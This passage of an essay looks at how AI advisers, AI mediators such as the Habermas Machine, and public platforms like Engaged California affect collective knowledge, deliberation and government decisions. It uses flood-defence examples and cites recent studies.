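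Some evidence supports the first step in the argument. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) cites a 25 percent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar decline on Wikipedia in the subjects that ChatGPT covers well. But if people mostly stopped posting questions that had easy answers, little knowledge was lost. No study has measured the kind of collapse the model describes.

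The model implies a drastic policy. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the research centre at MIT that published the paper, describes a temporary ban on AI agents while people rebuild the stock of knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the agents' accuracy. A government would have to make the homeowner's flood advice worse on purpose, and it would need to know exactly what level of accuracy causes collapse. In the model, the best level for very large communities that are prone to collapse is more than 80 percent of the level that causes it, so setting the cap slightly too high could be disastrous.

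A much safer response is to make it easier for people to share what they learn, through public forums, professional networks and open archives. In the model this always makes people better off and lowers the risk of collapse. Kallel also recommends it, and a government could do it without being sure the model is right.

### Why prudent people can form an imprudent society

Even when people judge independently and know plenty, choices that are wise for each of them can be bad for their society. Suppose 1,000 households live behind an old embankment. Repairing it would cost each household 200 and save each of them 600 in average flood damage. But the 600 of damage prevented by one household's payment is spread over all 1,000 households, so the one that pays gets back only 0.60. An adviser that served only the homeowner would tell her to keep her money. If all her neighbours had equally good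 advisers, nobody would pay, and each household would be 400 worse off than if all had paid.

Better advice does not solve this problem, and it may make people quicker to notice that they can leave the cost to others. An agreement or a tax does help. An AI adviser could still be useful by looking for such a solution, for instance by proposing that each household pledge 200 on condition that the others pay too.

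People who are not yet born cannot join such an agreement. Even if the sea wall will mostly protect them, they can't vote for it or offer to share the cost. A mayor who faces an election in three years may fully understand the forecast and still prefer to repair the roads. Voters who care about their descendants can press the mayor to build the wall, but a voter whose adviser considers only her own finances has no reason to.

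Competition can also put careful actors at a disadvantage. Each year, an insurer might expect ordinary claims of 90 per policy and a 1 percent chance of a flood that would cost it 2,000 per policy. Leaving aside its other costs, it has to charge 110 to break even. A rival that ignores the flood risk can charge 95 and still make a profit in most years. The chance of no flood in the next ten years is 90 percent, and by then the careful insurer may have no customers left. Its managers could have an excellent forecast and be unable to afford to act on it. Regulators can protect such a firm by requiring every insurer to hold enough money for a flood, but countries that compete in the same way have no regulator above them.

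AI might help here by making other people's behaviour easier to see. Forethought proposes automating the work of analysts who study public records, so that anyone reading about a company's or government's decision could see who gains from it and what may be behind it. Parties to an agreement could then check more easily whether the others were keeping to it. Forethought also expects that when many people see similar analyses, it will be harder for anyone to exploit what others don't know. But the most important information is often secret, and powerful organisations would learn to reveal only what suited them.

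People who have all read the same analysis can agree more easily on a sea wall, but if the analysis is wrong, they will agree to build the wrong one. A society needs enough independent analysts to catch such mistakes before it acts.

### AI as a mediator

People usually reach agreements on matters like the sea wall through politics, and researchers have tested whether AI can help. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the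 system combines the predicted rankings as if counting votes in an election. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system writes new versions for them to vote on.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the trial involved 5,734 UK residents. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The groups were also less divided afterwards. The statements revised after the round of criticism gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight.

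A group can agree on something imprudent. The trial included a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population, but *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) notes that this assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that such assemblies normally include. Participants who were wrong about a risk therefore had little chance to find out. The system also looks for statements that group members will endorse, and none of them speaks for future generations. A council that used the system might agree to delay the sea wall.

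*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes a more basic objection by Volpe, who argues that a system designed to produce consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Real disagreements can be useful, and a carefully worded statement may hide them.

DeepMind has more recently tried using AI to improve a group's discussion instead of writing its conclusion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss one of three disputed policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, members of some groups each spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

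The researchers scored each discussion on qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they treated counterarguments with respect. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, which puts the average chatbot group ahead of about 62 percent of the video groups. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed about the policy.

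Earlier evidence on AI that only asks questions was mixed. Li and colleagues cite studies in which Socratic-style conversations sharpened people's logical judgement, but Ming's "Socratic" model did not make forecasters more accurate. The new result suggests that such questions can improve a real discussion between people, but the study measured how people argued and did not test whether they reached wiser conclusions. The same language model conducted the reflective conversations and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favoured the kind of reasoning it had encouraged. Li and colleagues reduced this worry by comparing its scores with those of a second model and having people check 108 messages.

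To remove most of the human effort from deliberation, *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that AI mediators can handle thousands of opinions, but that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Representatives could let more people take part, but those people would miss hearing the other side themselves, which is how a discussion might make them more prudent.

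### Whether officials changed their decisions

Public deliberation without AI has changed important decisions. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States revised its system for allocating donated kidneys after consulting patients, doctors and the public. The new system weighs ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. The process took 20 years. If AI could deliver a similar result in one year, many patients would benefit.

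California has made one of the largest attempts to use AI in this way. After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, the state invited survivors to discuss their priorities on an online platform, Engaged California. AI tools there can sort thousands of contributions by theme (Weinberg 2026, *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*). The process took six months, according to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*, and produced an action plan. In a second round, the state asked its employees how to improve the government's work, and GovTech reports that more than 1,400 of them contributed 2,627 ideas.

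The state opened the programme to all residents in May 2026, with AI policy as the subject. In the results published that October, participants most strongly supported holding AI companies responsible for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026).

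It is much less clear what officials did differently as a result. According to the October announcement, the recommendations would help guide policy. In the Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, the office's director promised that governments would use the survivors' responses as a road map. GovTech goes further and says the wildfire discussions helped shape the state's response. None of these statements shows that an official switched plans because of what residents said.

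Weinberg notes that public participation is repeatedly criticized because citizens deliberate and make recommendations, and then nobody can trace what became of them. Public bodies often lack staff who can judge the AI tools they buy, let alone follow the tools' effects. A California Assembly bill, *AB 2103* (2026), proposed to write Engaged California into law from 2027 and to set reporting requirements. Those reports would be most valuable if they had to list what officials did about each recommendation.

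AI summaries can also leave out the comments that matter most for prudence. In Weinberg's example, a transport plan attracts 10,000 comments, and 200 of them describe its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary may fold those 200 into a general category or drop them. A warning about an unlikely disaster could be lost in the same way, since it may come from only two or three engineers. A council should therefore have the system search for rare warnings separately, and not judge their importance by how many people mention them.

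Governments have seen more results from AI that detects present problems. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) describes a tool in the Australian state of Victoria that monitors symptoms reported across hospitals. Within four months, it had helped officials find and deal with six public health issues. In Uganda, a United Nations project analysed what people said on the radio, and the results informed the choice of development projects. The Victorian case comes closest to showing that AI changed what officials did, though doctors might have noticed some of the six problems without it. Responding to an outbreak this month is also much easier than preparing for a flood in 2080.

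Long-range forecasts raise problems that disease monitoring largely avoids. Pérez-Ortiz warns that a forecast can cause the event it predicts. If a trusted government system announced that a bank would probably fail, customers would withdraw their money, which might make the bank fail. A forecast can also prevent the event. If a warning persuades the council to build the wall and the town stays dry, critics may say the warning was wrong. Governments should therefore publish forecasts for each option, such as the risk of flooding with the wall and without it.

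Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main early users of advanced forecasting and scenario tools, because the tools may take a lot of time and computing power to use well. But even if a tool would benefit a whole ministry, someone there must be willing to risk their reputation on it. An official who has spent five years defending a project has little reason to commission a forecast that might get it cancelled. Public forecasts would be harder for such an official to ignore, since opponents and journalists could read them.

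Governments could test fairly cheaply whether these tools change officials' decisions. Officials would write down what they intended to do before seeing a forecast or the residents' recommendations, then publish that plan alongside their final decision and the reasons for any change. If a state introduced the tools in different towns in random order, it could compare those towns with the ones still waiting to see what officials would have done without the tools.
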